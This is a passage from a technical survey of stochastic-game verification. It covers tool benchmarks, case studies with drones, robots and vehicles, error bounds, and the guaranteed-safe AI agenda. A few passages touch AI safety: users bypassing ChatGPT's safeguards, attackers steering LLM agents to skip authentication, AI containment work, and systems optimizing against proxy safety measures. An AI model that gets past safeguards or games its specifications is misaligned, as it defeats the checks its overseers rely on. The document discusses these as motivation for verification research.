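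| Tool | Games | Objectives | Method | Sound bounds by default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM-games 3 | turn-based, concurrent, timed | rPATL, multiple objectives, equilibria | value iteration | no |
| Tempest | turn-based | rPATL, long-run averages, shields | value iteration | not in 2021, added since |
| PET 2 | turn-based | reachability, safety, long-run averages | value iteration from both sides | yes |
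| GIST | turn-based | endless behaviour with probability 1 | reductions to simpler games | not applicable (yes/no answers) |
| Uppaal Stratego | timed, with costs | time and cost | model checking, simulation, learning | no |

Weise's *An Implementation of a Direct Reduction from Parity to Reachability* (2025) presents Stargate, a tool for the parity objectives that rPATL* needs. Stargate turns a stochastic parity game into a reachability game and passes it to a solver such as PRISM-games. The rounding problem with Berthon and colleagues' tiny probabilities remains if that solver uses floating-point numbers. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024) describes the 2023 tool competition, in which stochastic games were one of ten categories.

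### Turn-based games

The oldest measurements, from the 2013 paper, come from a 2.8 GHz PC with 32 GB of memory.

| Model | States | Transitions | Build (s) | Solve (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team formation, 5 players | 2,366,305 | 2,893,536 | 36.9 | 12.9 |
| Two investors | 2,931,643 | 9,688,354 | 45.9 | 820.8 |
| Energy management, 7 households | 6,241,312 | 19,678,246 | 210.7 | 1,054.8 |

The last two solving times date from 2013, and the 2018 overview repeats them rounded to the second. Parker says that solving time grows roughly in proportion to the number of states within one family of models. In the energy family it grew faster. Going from five households to seven multiplied the number of states by 8.4 and the solving time by 17. The differences in speed between families are much larger, with the investor model taking about 50 times as long per state as team formation.

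Tools can handle only much smaller models when there are several objectives. Solving a drone mission model with 6,251 states and two objectives took 652 seconds at an accuracy of 0.1 and 871 seconds at 0.01, on the same kind of PC.

All these runs used explicit storage, which records every state and transition separately. A decision diagram instead stores the game as a graph of yes/no questions about the bits that encode a state, an action and a next state. Each path through the questions ends in a transition probability. If two branches continue in the same way, the diagram stores the continuation once, so regular models can take very little space.

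In 2022, Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues compared the two forms of storage in PRISM-games in *Symbolic Verification and Strategy Synthesis for Turn-based Stochastic Games*. They used a 2.1 GHz Intel Xeon Gold with 16 GB of memory for Java.

| Model | States | Build, explicit | Build, diagram | Solve, explicit | Solve, diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder and observer | 1,436,404 | 18.8 | 1.0 | 1,558 | 161 |
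| Three investors | 4,058,751 | 48.5 | 0.1 | 256 | 16 |
| Navigation among people | 8,732,493 | 10,010 | 2.7 | 323 | 62 |
| Task scheduling | 9,623,138 | 169 | 4.6 | 1,934 | 6,636 |
| Navigation, larger | 17,052,941 | out of memory | 4.8 | out of memory | 169 |

With explicit storage, the game with 8.7 million states took almost three hours to build and five minutes to solve. The diagram for the largest model has only 118,262 nodes. Strategies are also smaller when stored as diagrams. For the 8.7-million-state model, the strategy took up 4.6 MB as a diagram and 33.3 MB as a list.

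Diagrams can speed up one phase of solving and slow down the other. The solver first analyses the graph to find states with value 0 or 1 (or with infinite expected reward), and then iterates to calculate the remaining values. On the scheduling model, the graph analysis took 7.8 seconds with diagrams and 660 seconds with explicit storage, but the iteration took 6,624 seconds with diagrams and 1,268 seconds with explicit storage. Diagrams were probably slower in the iteration because the estimates soon differ from state to state, which leaves little to merge. PRISM already combines diagram storage with explicit calculation for simpler models.

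### Concurrent games and equilibria

The figures for concurrent games come from Kwiatkowska and colleagues' 2020 paper, whose experiments ran on a 2.1 GHz Intel Xeon with 16 GB of memory for Java. The table separates worst-case queries from queries for the best Nash equilibrium. Solving times include graph analysis for worst-case queries and solving the required MDPs for equilibrium queries.

| Model | States | Transitions | Build (s) | Worst-case query (s) | Equilibrium query (s) |
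|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two robots, 16 × 16 grid | 65,026 | 4,198,450 | 11.8 | 104 | 3,284 |
| Two robots, 24 × 24 grid | 330,626 | 23,049,650 | 62.5 | 802 | – |
| Investors, 18 months | 467,497 | 2,396,784 | 16.2 | – | 4,358 |
| User-centric network | 714,849 | 3,465,558 | 42.8 | 6,805 | – |
| Investors, 48 months | 1,972,773 | 10,435,876 | 70.3 | 3,165 | – |
| Shared radio channel | 3,334,681 | 17,834,254 | 118.8 | 4,151 | 2,850 |

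On the smaller robot grid, the equilibrium query took about 32 times as long as the worst-case query. The radio channel is by far the largest model but not the slowest, because each side has only one available action in nearly all of its states. When both sides have a choice of actions in almost every state, Kwiatkowska and colleagues put the limit for two hours of computation at hundreds of thousands of states for worst-case queries and tens of thousands for equilibria. Parker's 2024 figures of about three million states for concurrent games and two million for equilibria therefore apply only to favourable models. For turn-based games he gave ten million.

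### What sets the limits

For the larger robot grid, the worst-case query took 67 rounds over 330,626 states. With one linear programme per state in each round, that is up to 22 million programmes. This phase took 745 seconds, or about 34 microseconds per programme. The programmes are small because each robot has at most three moves. In the user-centric network, one side has up to 16 actions and the other up to 8, and one model took longer to solve than the radio channel model despite having less than a quarter as many states.

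Equilibria are even harder to compute, because the solver finds all the equilibria of each one-round game before it picks the best. With 16 actions per player, there are about 4.3 billion ways to choose which actions the players mix. One randomly generated game of that size took 2,370 seconds with Yices, the faster of the two solvers Kwiatkowska and colleagues tried. One structured game with only 12 actions per player had 523,251 equilibria and took 6,368 seconds. The number of players matters less in itself, because the tool merges them into coalitions, but merging multiplies the actions available to each coalition.

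Both states and transitions take up memory. On the robot grid, a pair of moves can have nine outcomes, since each robot may drift to either side, and there are up to nine pairs of moves. Each state therefore has up to 81 transitions, and the average on the larger grid is 70. Adding a third robot would multiply the number of states by up to 576, to about 190 million.

A change in the modelling language can make a game smaller. Before version 3 of PRISM-games, concurrent models needed extra intermediate states whenever one random event changed several players' variables. In version 3, released in 2020, a single command can make all of these changes. Kwiatkowska and colleagues attribute their shorter running times partly to the smaller models.

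Partial exploration avoids building parts of the game that hardly affect the answer. In Meggendorfer and Weininger's example, a device picks a network address at random in a nearly empty network. Ten collisions in a row are so unlikely that the solver can assume the worst about what follows and still get a precise result. PET, like Eisentraut and colleagues' solver, simulates runs to find the states that matter. Partial exploration helps little when play can easily reach most of the states.

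Topological ordering, which solves the last part of a game first, can also save a lot of time. If a model counts down 100 time steps with 10,000 states each, updating all million states in every round takes 100 rounds, or 100 million updates. Working backwards from the last step takes one update per state, or one million in total.

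## What have case studies with autonomous and human-operated systems found?

The energy-management game with 6.2 million states, one of the largest that PRISM-games solved in 2013, came from a study of an electricity protocol for neighbourhoods. Researchers have also applied game models to drones, robot arms, cars, aircraft and computer networks. Most of the results come only from models, as the table shows for six of the studies.

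| System | Players | Left to chance | Largest game (states) | Tested with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household electricity | households | who needs power, and for how long | 6,241,312 | model only |
| Drone with an operator | drone, operator | image quality, workload | 6,251 | model only |
| Drone under GPS attack | drone, attacker | the operator's accuracy | 2,165,888 | people at a simulator |
| Urban driving | car, hazards | which hazards are possible, accidents | 1,527 | model only |
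| Aircraft power supply | switch controllers, environment | reliability of the parts | 24,744 per component | model only |
| Vehicle meeting pedestrians | vehicle, pedestrian | only the players' own random choices | – | a real vehicle and 27 people |

### An electricity protocol that rewarded cheating

In a microgrid, households get part of their electricity from local sources such as wind and sunlight, and they must avoid switching everything on at once. In the protocol that Chen and colleagues analysed, the price of running a load, such as a washing machine, is the number of loads running in the neighbourhood at that moment. A household starts its load if the price is below an agreed limit, and otherwise starts it only with an agreed probability. Four loads at the same time cost 4 each, or 16 in total, while four short loads one after another cost 4 in total. The protocol's designers had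 shown by simulation that it cuts peak demand and cost as long as every household follows it.

In the game, each household is a player. Chance decides which household the grid's manager contacts in each step, whether it has a load to run and how long the load lasts. Chen and colleagues took the probability of a load from the designers' daily demand curve and covered three days of 16 steps each. They checked this property:

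(1/|C|) × ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ Rmax=? [F0 end]

This is the highest expected reward per member that a group C of households can guarantee. A household's reward in each step is the number of loads it runs divided by their cost.

Chen and colleagues first let all the households choose together to find the best starting probability for everyone to agree on. They then fixed that probability and allowed a group to ignore the price limit. A single household or a small group could guarantee its members more than any larger group could, including all the households together. This is probably because households that keep the rule hold back when the price is high, which leaves cheaper electricity for those that don't.

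An MDP with one planner for all the households would have given only the cooperative result, and the designers' simulations covered only obedient households. Neither method shows what a household gains by cheating. To find that out, the analyst has to vary which households may deviate, which in rPATL only requires changing the coalition.

As a repair, Chen and colleagues let the manager cancel one load per step whenever the price was above the limit. When they reran the same queries, full cooperation gave the best result and small groups no longer gained by breaking the rule. They checked only up to seven households because the model roughly triples in size with each added household, so they did not prove that the repair works for a neighbourhood of a hundred.

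In the same paper, Chen and colleagues studied three to five sensors that must agree on the best of three targets. They assumed that some sensors were faulty and behaved as badly as possible. The others could still bring about agreement in good time after losing a few sensors. Less intuitively, when the controlled sensors had to be able to finish on less than 0.5 millijoules on average, a single sensor recovered from a bad starting position better than any larger group.

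This may be due more to the property being checked than to the sensors. Sending one message uses 1 millijoule and looking at a target once uses 0.1. The energy limit applies to the whole group, so it is tighter for a larger group. The formula uses the Fc reward, so a group can meet the limit without agreeing on the best target. The analysis also assumes that the healthy sensors know which ones are faulty, so Chen and colleagues call their figures upper bounds on performance.

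### One drone operator, modelled twice

*Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting With Human Operators* (Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues, 2015) modelled a surveillance drone first as an MDP and then as a game. The drone flies itself over a road network with six waypoints, and a human operator steers its camera. If an image is bad, the drone circles again, which takes 10 time units, compared with 60 for flying one road segment. At three of the waypoints, the operator also chooses the next road.

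The MDP models the operator's behavior entirely with probabilities. The workload is low or high with equal probability, and the operator typically gets a good image with probability 0.9 under low workload and 0.8 under high. After a certain number of images, fatigue multiplies both probabilities by a factor such as 0.7. The operator's choice of roads also follows fixed probabilities, since the drone's planner would otherwise make those choices.

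For a mission to three of the waypoints, the fastest plan took about 400 time units and entered a restricted zone 0.75 times on average. Avoiding those zones completely took at least 1,040 time units. The best plan also depended on the operator, using 8 units of fuel with one who always avoids restricted zones and 5 with one who tends to fly through them.

Fatigue mattered less than the operator's choice of roads. If the workload varies independently from image to image, a fresh operator needs 1/0.85, or about 1.18, images per waypoint and a tired one needs about 1.68. Fatigue therefore adds about 5 time units per waypoint, while choosing the wrong road adds at least 60.

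In the game, the operator chooses roads and angles of approach freely. Feng and colleagues assume the worst case because they can't, or don't want to, restrict what an operator may do, not because they regard operators as hostile. But an operator with complete freedom could send the drone around the same three waypoints forever and never let it visit all six. They therefore added a delegation probability, which is the chance that the operator leaves the choice of road to the drone. At 0.4, the drone chooses at two in five checkpoints on average.

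For delegation probabilities between 0.4 and 1, the expected time for the three-waypoint mission stayed between 300 and 500 units. With no delegation, it was about 3,500. The MDP gave about 400, though some other settings differed. The assumption about the operator can change the expected time almost ninefold, far more than fatigue and workload do, though the model describes those in detail.

Feng and colleagues call these numbers fictional, and none came from observing an operator, but the direction of each effect follows research on human performance. In one study they cite, people's response rates in monitoring tasks began to fall after as little as three minutes and levelled off at 70–80% of the starting rate. Feng and colleagues expect the delegation probability to be easier to measure than road choices, because it doesn't depend on a particular map or mission.

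A proposed compromise between the two models lets the operator use any mixture of a few typical patterns of behaviour. These patterns are the corners of an uncertainty set, as in a robust MDP. Solving the game shows which pattern limits the drone's performance, so the engineer knows which behaviour to study next. An MDP can't show this because it contains only one pattern.

### An operator who helps against an attacker

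It is better to model an operator's mistakes as random when there are data on them. Elfar, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols*, studied a drone that receives false GPS signals from an attacker. The drone's other sensors would detect large errors, so the attacker can only push it off course gradually. When the drone tries to fly north, it may actually fly north-west, north or north-east. At any point the drone can ask its operator to compare the camera picture with the map.

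The attacker plays against the drone and its operator. The operator judges the drone's position correctly with a probability that depends on the drone's actual and estimated positions.

An ordinary turn-based game would let the drone see its true position, which the attack hides. Elfar and colleagues avoid this by changing the order of moves. In their model, the drone makes all its moves up to the next check, and then the attacker makes the corresponding moves. The drone can't react to deviations that haven't happened yet, so PRISM-games can solve the model as an ordinary game. Storing the drone's moves makes the model larger. On a 10 × 10 map, the model has 948 states with a check after three moves and 2,165,888 with a check after eight. The larger game took 5,497 seconds to build and 44 to solve.

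To learn how operators check a position, Elfar and colleagues had 36 people make 641 attempts at a simulator.

| Method | Share of attempts | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing road patterns | 59.3% | 15.0% |
| Looking at terrain | 23.7% | 20.4% |
| Looking for landmarks | 17.0% | 19.3% |

The overall error rate was about 17%. These attempts could not cover every pair of places on a map, so the probabilities in the game come from a separate survey in which participants rated how similar two places looked on a scale from 1 to 5. A machine-learning model extended the ratings to other pairs. This is the weakest step in the study because a similarity rating doesn't measure how often people answer correctly. The model also ignores skill and workload, and assumes that repeating a check doesn't change the chance of getting it right.

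Elfar and colleagues computed the highest probability with which a drone can stay out of hazard zones until it reaches a checkpoint and the operator confirms its position there. The longer the drone flew without a check, the lower the guaranteed probability of a correct judgement. For the whole mission, the guaranteed probability of reaching the target was 0 unless the drone could ask for more than four checks. They also had to forbid attacks during the first stretch of the flight, because otherwise the drone could never have been sure of arriving.

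Modeling GPS errors as random in an MDP would make the attack look much less dangerous, because random drift seldom takes a drone to a place that looks like its planned position, whereas an attacker steers it toward such places. The best route in the game passes through areas where the surroundings make a wrong position easy to recognize.

Elfar and colleagues also tested this idea with people, without flying a real drone. They showed participants a target and two places where an attack could take the drone, one for the shortest route and one for the safest. Participants who had enough time found the place on the safest route less likely to be mistaken for the target. Answers from another group, who felt rushed, showed no significant difference.

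### A person who interferes, but not forever

*Stochastic Games for Interactive Manipulation Domains* (Muvvala, Wells and colleagues, 2024) considers a robot arm that builds an arch from blocks while a person may move them. In the paper's example, the robot's grasp fails at random 10% of the time. The person's behavior is harder to model. Fixed probabilities are unrealistic because people have aims of their own, but a fully hostile person could keep taking the arch apart forever.

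Earlier work assumed that the person would intervene at most a fixed number of times, such as 30. Muvvala and colleagues object that a robot using this model stops guarding against interventions after the thirtieth, even though the previous 30 are reason to expect another. They propose either using a ratio, such as one human move for every two robot moves, or assigning some probability that each intervention is the last.

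In a simplified example, a robot has to stack three blocks and a person can remove one at a time. If the person can remove a block after every placement, they can keep the stack empty forever, so the value of the game is 0. If they can remove one only after every two placements, the robot has one block left after the first round and finishes in the second. If each intervention has a probability of at least 0.1 of being the last, the robot finishes with probability 1, after at most ten interventions on average.

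The person in this model still chooses which block to move and where, so the robot plans for the worst choice. The model limits only the amount of interference, so the engineer has to measure one number, as with Feng and colleagues' delegation probability, rather than a whole pattern of behaviour.

People don't wait for their turn, so Muvvala and colleagues treat grasping and placing as actions that nobody can interrupt and give the person priority at all other times. This makes the game turn-based and easier to solve. They also built the model outside PRISM-games and imported it, which improved scalability by two orders of magnitude.

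### A car on village roads

The urban driving study in Parker's survey uses maps of two English villages. When the car enters a road segment, a set of up to two possible hazards is drawn at random, with hazards more likely on longer roads. The environment player then picks one, and the car chooses how to react.

| Hazard | Reactions and their accident probability |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian | brake 0.01, change lane 0.03, honk 0.04 |
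| Traffic jam | honk 0.01, make a U-turn 0.02 |
| Obstacle | change lane 0.02, make a U-turn 0.02 |

The controller had to reach the target with probability at least 0.7, avoid accidents with probability at least 0.7, and collect at least 6 units of road quality on average. PRISM-games found a controller that met all three requirements at once for both villages, in models with 501 and 1,527 states.

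On the map of the larger village, the controller sometimes takes roads that lead away from the target. This happens because it only has to arrive in 70% of runs, which leaves it free to favor good roads, and not because of a fault in the solver. The accident requirement is also loose enough that a car can meet 35 hazards, each with a 1% risk of an accident, and still satisfy it.

The definition of an accident also has a gap. A reaction that breaks a traffic rule, such as changing lanes on a single-lane road, ends the run but doesn't count as an accident. A car that broke a rule at the first hazard would therefore score perfectly on the accident requirement, though the requirement to arrive makes this behaviour unattractive. An engineer who looked only at the three guaranteed figures would miss this, so the strategy is worth inspecting too. The accident probabilities are inputs chosen for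 a prototype, and the cars drove only in the model.

### A real vehicle among pedestrians

A car that treats every pedestrian as an opponent has to give way every time, and people soon learn that they can walk in front of it. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. Many researchers therefore model other road users as pursuing their own goals rather than opposing the car. *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025) surveys such models. Some treat an intersection as a game of chicken, in which each driver wants to go first but a crash is worst for both. Others estimate from a driver's behaviour whether that driver is aggressive, or assume that people think only one or two steps ahead.

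Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested a controller based on the game of chicken on a real vehicle. The vehicle and a pedestrian approach the point where their paths cross, and in each turn both choose at the same time whether to go fast or slow. All payoffs, including the penalty for a crash, are measured in seconds. The controller solves the game in advance and picks its speed at random with the equilibrium probabilities.

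In a one-turn version of the game, suppose that yielding delays a side by 1 second and a crash counts as a loss of U seconds. In the equilibrium where both sides choose at random, each pushes on with probability 1/U, because the other side then loses 1 second on average whether it yields or not. For U = 100, the value Soni and Fox gave their vehicle, each pushes on 1% of the time and they collide once in 10,000 encounters. For U = 3, each pushes on a third of the time and they collide in one encounter out of nine. In the full game, both sides become more likely to yield as they get closer.

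Soni and Fox had 27 people cross the vehicle's path 20 times each. The pedestrian went first in 57% of the conflicts and the vehicle in 43%. The closer pedestrians came, the more likely they were to have yielded, as the model predicts. In the best-fitting model, a crash was only as bad as losing 3 seconds.

This number is weak evidence about traffic, because the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second and the participants had to take small steps, which slowed them by a similar ratio. A passenger could also cut the power at any moment by releasing a handle. In the model, a "crash" may also be an unpleasantly close pass, for which 3 seconds is more plausible.

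Another problem with the fit is that it assumes both sides assign the same cost to a crash and play the equilibrium, but the vehicle used a crash cost of 100 seconds. In the one-turn version, a pedestrian with a crash cost of 3 seconds who faces this vehicle loses 0.03 seconds on average by pushing on and 1 second by yielding, so that pedestrian should never yield. The participants often yielded, so they probably didn't know how likely the vehicle was to yield.

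The participants involved in the three emergency stops said that they had been testing the person with the handle and would have been less aggressive without that protection. An MDP built from their recorded behaviour would therefore include a frequency of risky crossings that exists only because of the safety device. Still, the controller has no worst-case guarantee, because it plays only one side of an equilibrium.

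### Drones on hardware and in simulation

Reactive synthesis constructs controllers automatically from logical requirements, which are *realizable* if some controller can meet them whatever the environment does. *Realizability Is Not Enough* (2026) follows such controllers from the solver to real drones. Its games contain no probabilities. The requirements have the form "if the environment keeps these assumptions, the robot keeps these guarantees", and the solver proves that the computed strategy satisfies the requirements.

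The proof covers only the strategy, so the researchers added a check for each later step. An auditing program looks for specified kinds of defect in the strategy. Simulations test its translation into the state machine that runs on the robot, and flights test whether the drone does what the state machine computes. In several flights, the drone temporarily lost its external position signal and recovered. The researchers call the flights exploratory and don't derive a reliability figure from them.

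*UC-PSRO* (2026) studies opposing drone swarms with learned strategies. Each round trains a new strategy against the opponent's current ones, and a linear program then finds the best mixture for each side. The approach scales to games too large for any model checker to enumerate, but it gives no bound that holds against every opponent. The ranges, speeds and kill probabilities are placeholders. The ranking of the methods compared may change with more training, since some were still improving when training stopped.

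### Aircraft, networks and AI agents

In an aircraft's electrical system, controllers operate switches that connect generators to the power lines. Generators can fail and switches take time to act. The designers wanted to keep the lines powered as much of the time as possible while limiting the rate of failures. Splitting the network into two games linked by contracts matches the hardware, because the components are physically separate and exchange little information. Parker reports that without a switch delay, each game has 7,296 states, less than a third as many as with a delay, and takes 8 to 10 minutes to solve.

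Parker describes two studies in computer security, where the attacker is a natural opponent. One concerns attacks on the Domain Name System, which translates internet names into addresses. In these attacks, an attacker tries to flood a server with traffic. The other concerns a system that tracks goods with radio tags. Its designers translated a diagram of possible attacks, and the defences against each, into a two-player game. Solving the game gave the probability and cost of a successful attack when the defender responds as well as possible.

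Kwiatkowska and colleagues applied concurrent games to robots, computer security and networks. They found that models with simultaneous moves were more accurate than turn-based ones for some of these systems, and that equilibrium strategies sometimes served both sides better than worst-case ones. Because the probabilities in such models are usually estimates, *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) extends PRISM-games to accept ranges instead of exact values. The problem reduces to another two-player game if the players' goals are directly opposed; otherwise, nature becomes a third player that picks the probabilities that are worst for the players' total payoff.

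This kind of analysis has barely begun for AI agents built on large language models. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) found only one study in its collection that addresses probabilistic safety. That study, ProbGuard, learns a Markov chain from an agent's behaviour. AgentGuard, which is outside the collection, learns an MDP while the agent runs and checks it with a probabilistic model checker. The survey proposes requirements such as "the probability of accessing data without prior authentication is less than 0.01". A Markov chain learned from past runs can estimate that probability for the conditions in those runs, but it gives no bound when an attacker studies the agent to find inputs that make it skip authentication.

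## When does a guarantee computed in a game hold outside the model?

A solver proves a guarantee about a model, and most of the case studies went no further. The guarantee also holds for the real system if some environment strategy gives every sequence of states the same probability in the model as it has in reality. The controller achieves the guaranteed probability against every environment strategy, including this one, so there is no need to identify it.

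Four conditions together ensure that such a strategy exists:

1. The environment player's actions include everything the real environment can do.
2. The probabilities that the model fixes are right, or lie within the ranges it allows, whatever happened earlier in the run.
3. When the controller chooses, it can observe everything its strategy depends on.
4. The deployed code takes the actions that the strategy prescribes.

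The property must also describe what people care about, since a true guarantee about the wrong event is of little use.

### How each condition can fail

Suppose people sometimes lean on the robot in the corridor, which the model leaves out. When someone does, the trip succeeds with probability 0.3, ends in a crash with probability 0.1, and otherwise sends the robot back. The model guarantees that a robot that always uses the corridor eventually succeeds with probability at least 0.857, but if someone leans on it every time, that probability is 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. When in doubt, a modeller should include an action, because including one that never occurs can only lower the guarantee, while omitting one that does occur can make it false.

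New behaviour may also appear after deployment. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) mentions drivers who, once used to self-driving cars, become more aggressive around them. A failure rate measured over a million test miles would then be out of date.

The second condition fails if, for example, testers measured the effect of blocking only on a dry floor. If a blocked trip on a wet floor succeeds with probability 0.5 and crashes with probability 0.2, the worst case drops from 0.857 to 0.5/0.7, or 0.714.

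The third matters in the passing game where the robot sees which side the person has chosen and takes the other. The model guarantees that they pass. If the camera reports a random side one time in ten, they pass with probability 0.95. If it reports a random side for everyone in a dark coat, a person can lower that probability to 0.5 by wearing one.

The fourth condition fails if the navigation software sends the robot through the corridor on one visit in ten, although the strategy prescribes the detour. The guaranteed delivery probability falls only from 0.9 to 0.897, but the robot can now crash in about 1% of runs, whereas the detour had no risk of a crash.

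### How far wrong probabilities can move the value

Measured probabilities are never exactly right, so the second condition needs a margin. Let ε be the largest error in the probability of any set of next states, over all states and actions. Errors for single next states add up. If the probabilities of five next states are each 0.01 too high and those of five others are each 0.01 too low, ε is at least 0.05.

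Imagine running the model and the real system side by side with the same strategies. An analyst can draw their random moves jointly, so that both reach the same next state with probability at least 1 − ε at each step. After k steps they are still together with probability at least (1 − ε)^k. The probability of an event that depends only on those k steps therefore differs between them by at most

1 − (1 − ε)^k ≤ kε

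Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, prove this bound for Markov chains, including those with continuous states, and note that it extends to MDPs. It also holds for games, because if the success probability changes by at most this amount for every pair of strategies, so does the value.

| Error per step (ε) | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
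|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.096 | 0.634 | nearly 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.095 | 0.632 |
| 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.095 |

Suppose a patrol robot is guaranteed a probability of at least 0.99 of not crashing within 100 steps in the game, and ε is 0.001. The real probability of not crashing is then at least 0.895. If the same guarantee covers 1,000 steps, the lower bound falls to 0.358. Limiting the loss to 0.01 over 1,000 steps requires an ε of about 0.00001. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating the probability of even one outcome that precisely with 90% confidence takes more than 11 billion trials.

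Bian and Abate also show that no smaller bound holds in general. If a part never fails in the model but actually fails with probability ε at each step, the chance of failure within k steps is 0 in the model and exactly 1 − (1 − ε)^k in reality.

A particular game may be much less sensitive to errors than the general bound suggests. With a five-minute deadline, the corridor robot can make two trips and succeeds with probability 0.78. If ε is 0.02 on each trip, the general bound allows a loss of 0.040, but the worst errors of that size lower the probability to 0.58 + 0.3 × 0.58 = 0.754, a loss of 0.026. An engineer can compute the exact loss by replacing the probabilities with ranges and solving the robust version of the game.

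Merging states that behave almost alike introduces similar errors. Bian and Abate describe a chain of states in which neighbours are nearly the same, but the first is certain to reach a target and the last never does. Under one common definition of similarity, two states that lead to opposite ends of this chain still count as similar. For some pairs of states that behave identically in the model, an arbitrarily small error in the probabilities can make a standard measure of their difference jump. *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance* (2026) characterizes exactly the pairs of identically behaving states for which this can't happen.

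### Without a deadline

A part that fails with probability one in a million per second is almost certain to fail within a year. If the model leaves out this failure, the probability it guarantees over the long run can be off by 1, however small the failure probability per second is.

Chatterjee (2011), in *Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games*, proves that such jumps can't occur if the model and reality agree on which transitions are possible. He considers this realistic, because a modeller typically knows which variables can change and lacks only the exact probabilities. Let d be the largest error in a single transition probability, η the smallest positive probability in the model and n the number of states. The value of a turn-based or concurrent game then changes by at most

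(1 + d/η)^(2n) − 1

The corridor game has five states and a smallest probability of 0.05. For d = 0.001 the formula gives 0.22, although the value can change by only 0.001, from 0.9 to 0.899. The result is therefore more useful as a proof that small errors have small effects than as an estimate of those effects.

Discounting also limits the effect of model error, because late steps count for little. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor γ, the side-by-side argument bounds the change in the total reward by 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε)). For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, that is about 50 out of a maximum of 100, while the traditional formula γε/(1 − γ)² gives a bound of 99. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel, 2024) proves a tight bound that grows less than proportionally with the error.

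### True but useless guarantees

A guarantee can also hold but be useless. Suppose builders have closed the detour and blocking always sends the robot back unharmed. A person who never yields then keeps the value at 0, whatever the robot does. Since even standing still guarantees 0, the worst case gives no reason to prefer a strategy that tries to get past the person.

To see whether pessimism is the cause, the engineer can solve the model three times, treating the environment first as an opponent, then as a random process with measured frequencies, and finally as a partner in the robot's coalition. In the table's average case, people block one time in ten, except in the third row.

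| Version of the corridor | Worst case | Average | Cooperative | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | 0.9 | 0.943 | 0.95 | the guarantee costs little |
| No detour, blocking is harmless | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | one behaviour decides the worst case |
| No detour, a person must open a door and does so one time in ten | 0 | 0.095 | 0.95 | the robot depends on help |
| No detour, faulty wheels | 0.5 | 0.592 | 0.6 | the robot is the weak point |

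(With faulty wheels, a trip succeeds with probability 0.6 if the person yields. If the person blocks, it succeeds or crashes with probability 0.4 each, and otherwise the robot returns.)

In the second row, the opponent's optimal strategy is to block forever, so the engineer should check whether anyone in the building would do that. If nobody would, a small lower limit on the probability of yielding restores the value of 0.95. If a saboteur might, the answer of 0 is correct and the building needs another route. The average is only a diagnostic figure because it depends on frequencies that may change.

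### Guaranteed-safe AI

In a position paper, Dalrymple and colleagues argue for guarantees of this kind for AI systems in general, especially those that could do serious harm. They define "guaranteed safe" AI by three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* proves or bounds how well the system meets the specification in the world model. In the corridor example, these are the game, the rPATL formula and the solver.

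In one formal definition, the world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over next states and observations. If the specification assumes the worst distribution in each set, the result is a robust MDP with partial observations, which is a game against an opponent who picks the distributions.

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend nondeterminism for modelling people. The model contains a set of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier has to check the specification for every behaviour in the set. They doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both accurate and understandable, since an accurate one would amount to a general AI. A set of possible behaviours can stay simple because the modeller doesn't have to say which are likely.

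The world model also describes adversaries. For an AI that translates programs from one language to another, the world model includes a threat model of what an attacker can and can't do. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone is inadequate because an attacker may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs. Users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, after months of evaluation.

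"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks verifiers from level 0 to level 10, with ad hoc testing at level 1 and a sound bound on the probability of failure at level 9. Bounded value iteration reaches level 9 if rounding can't invalidate its bounds. Value iteration with the usual stopping rule doesn't reach level 9.

### ARIA's programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds this agenda through a £59 million programme that Dalrymple launched. The original plan was to demonstrate AI with mathematical guarantees in safety-critical industries, and so build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a verified "gatekeeper". One of the projects, which Parker co-leads, uses PRISM and probabilistic models to check AI that manages business processes (University of Oxford, *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025).

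In a November 2025 interview, ARIA (2025) explained that it had since stopped selecting a team to develop specialised machine learning for the programme, because it expected general AI models to acquire many of the needed abilities anyway. The £18 million set aside for that work went to tools for modelling and proof. Ammann adds in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 programme thesis, that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

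According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA has also cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems, though the first-round projects will run to their scheduled end. It is now spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove production-grade software and hardware secure, with targets ranging from the containment of AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. The programme, which ends in late 2027, has thus moved its immediate focus from models of the physical world to computer systems, whose behaviour is easier to specify. Ammann still wants the tools to handle both probabilities and uncertainty without probabilities, as stochastic games do.

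### Critics and replies

Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that the framework only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather researchers work directly on threat modelling, or asking what could go wrong. Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that engineers have known the practical limits of such proofs for decades, and doubts that strong guarantees against major AI threats are near. Dickson also points out that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules from which to build a model.

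Specifications are a second weakness, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. A measurable substitute for harm may work well until a system optimizes against it, as solvers do. If the corridor model counts only collisions as harm, a robot that charges at people until they run away counts as safe in the model.

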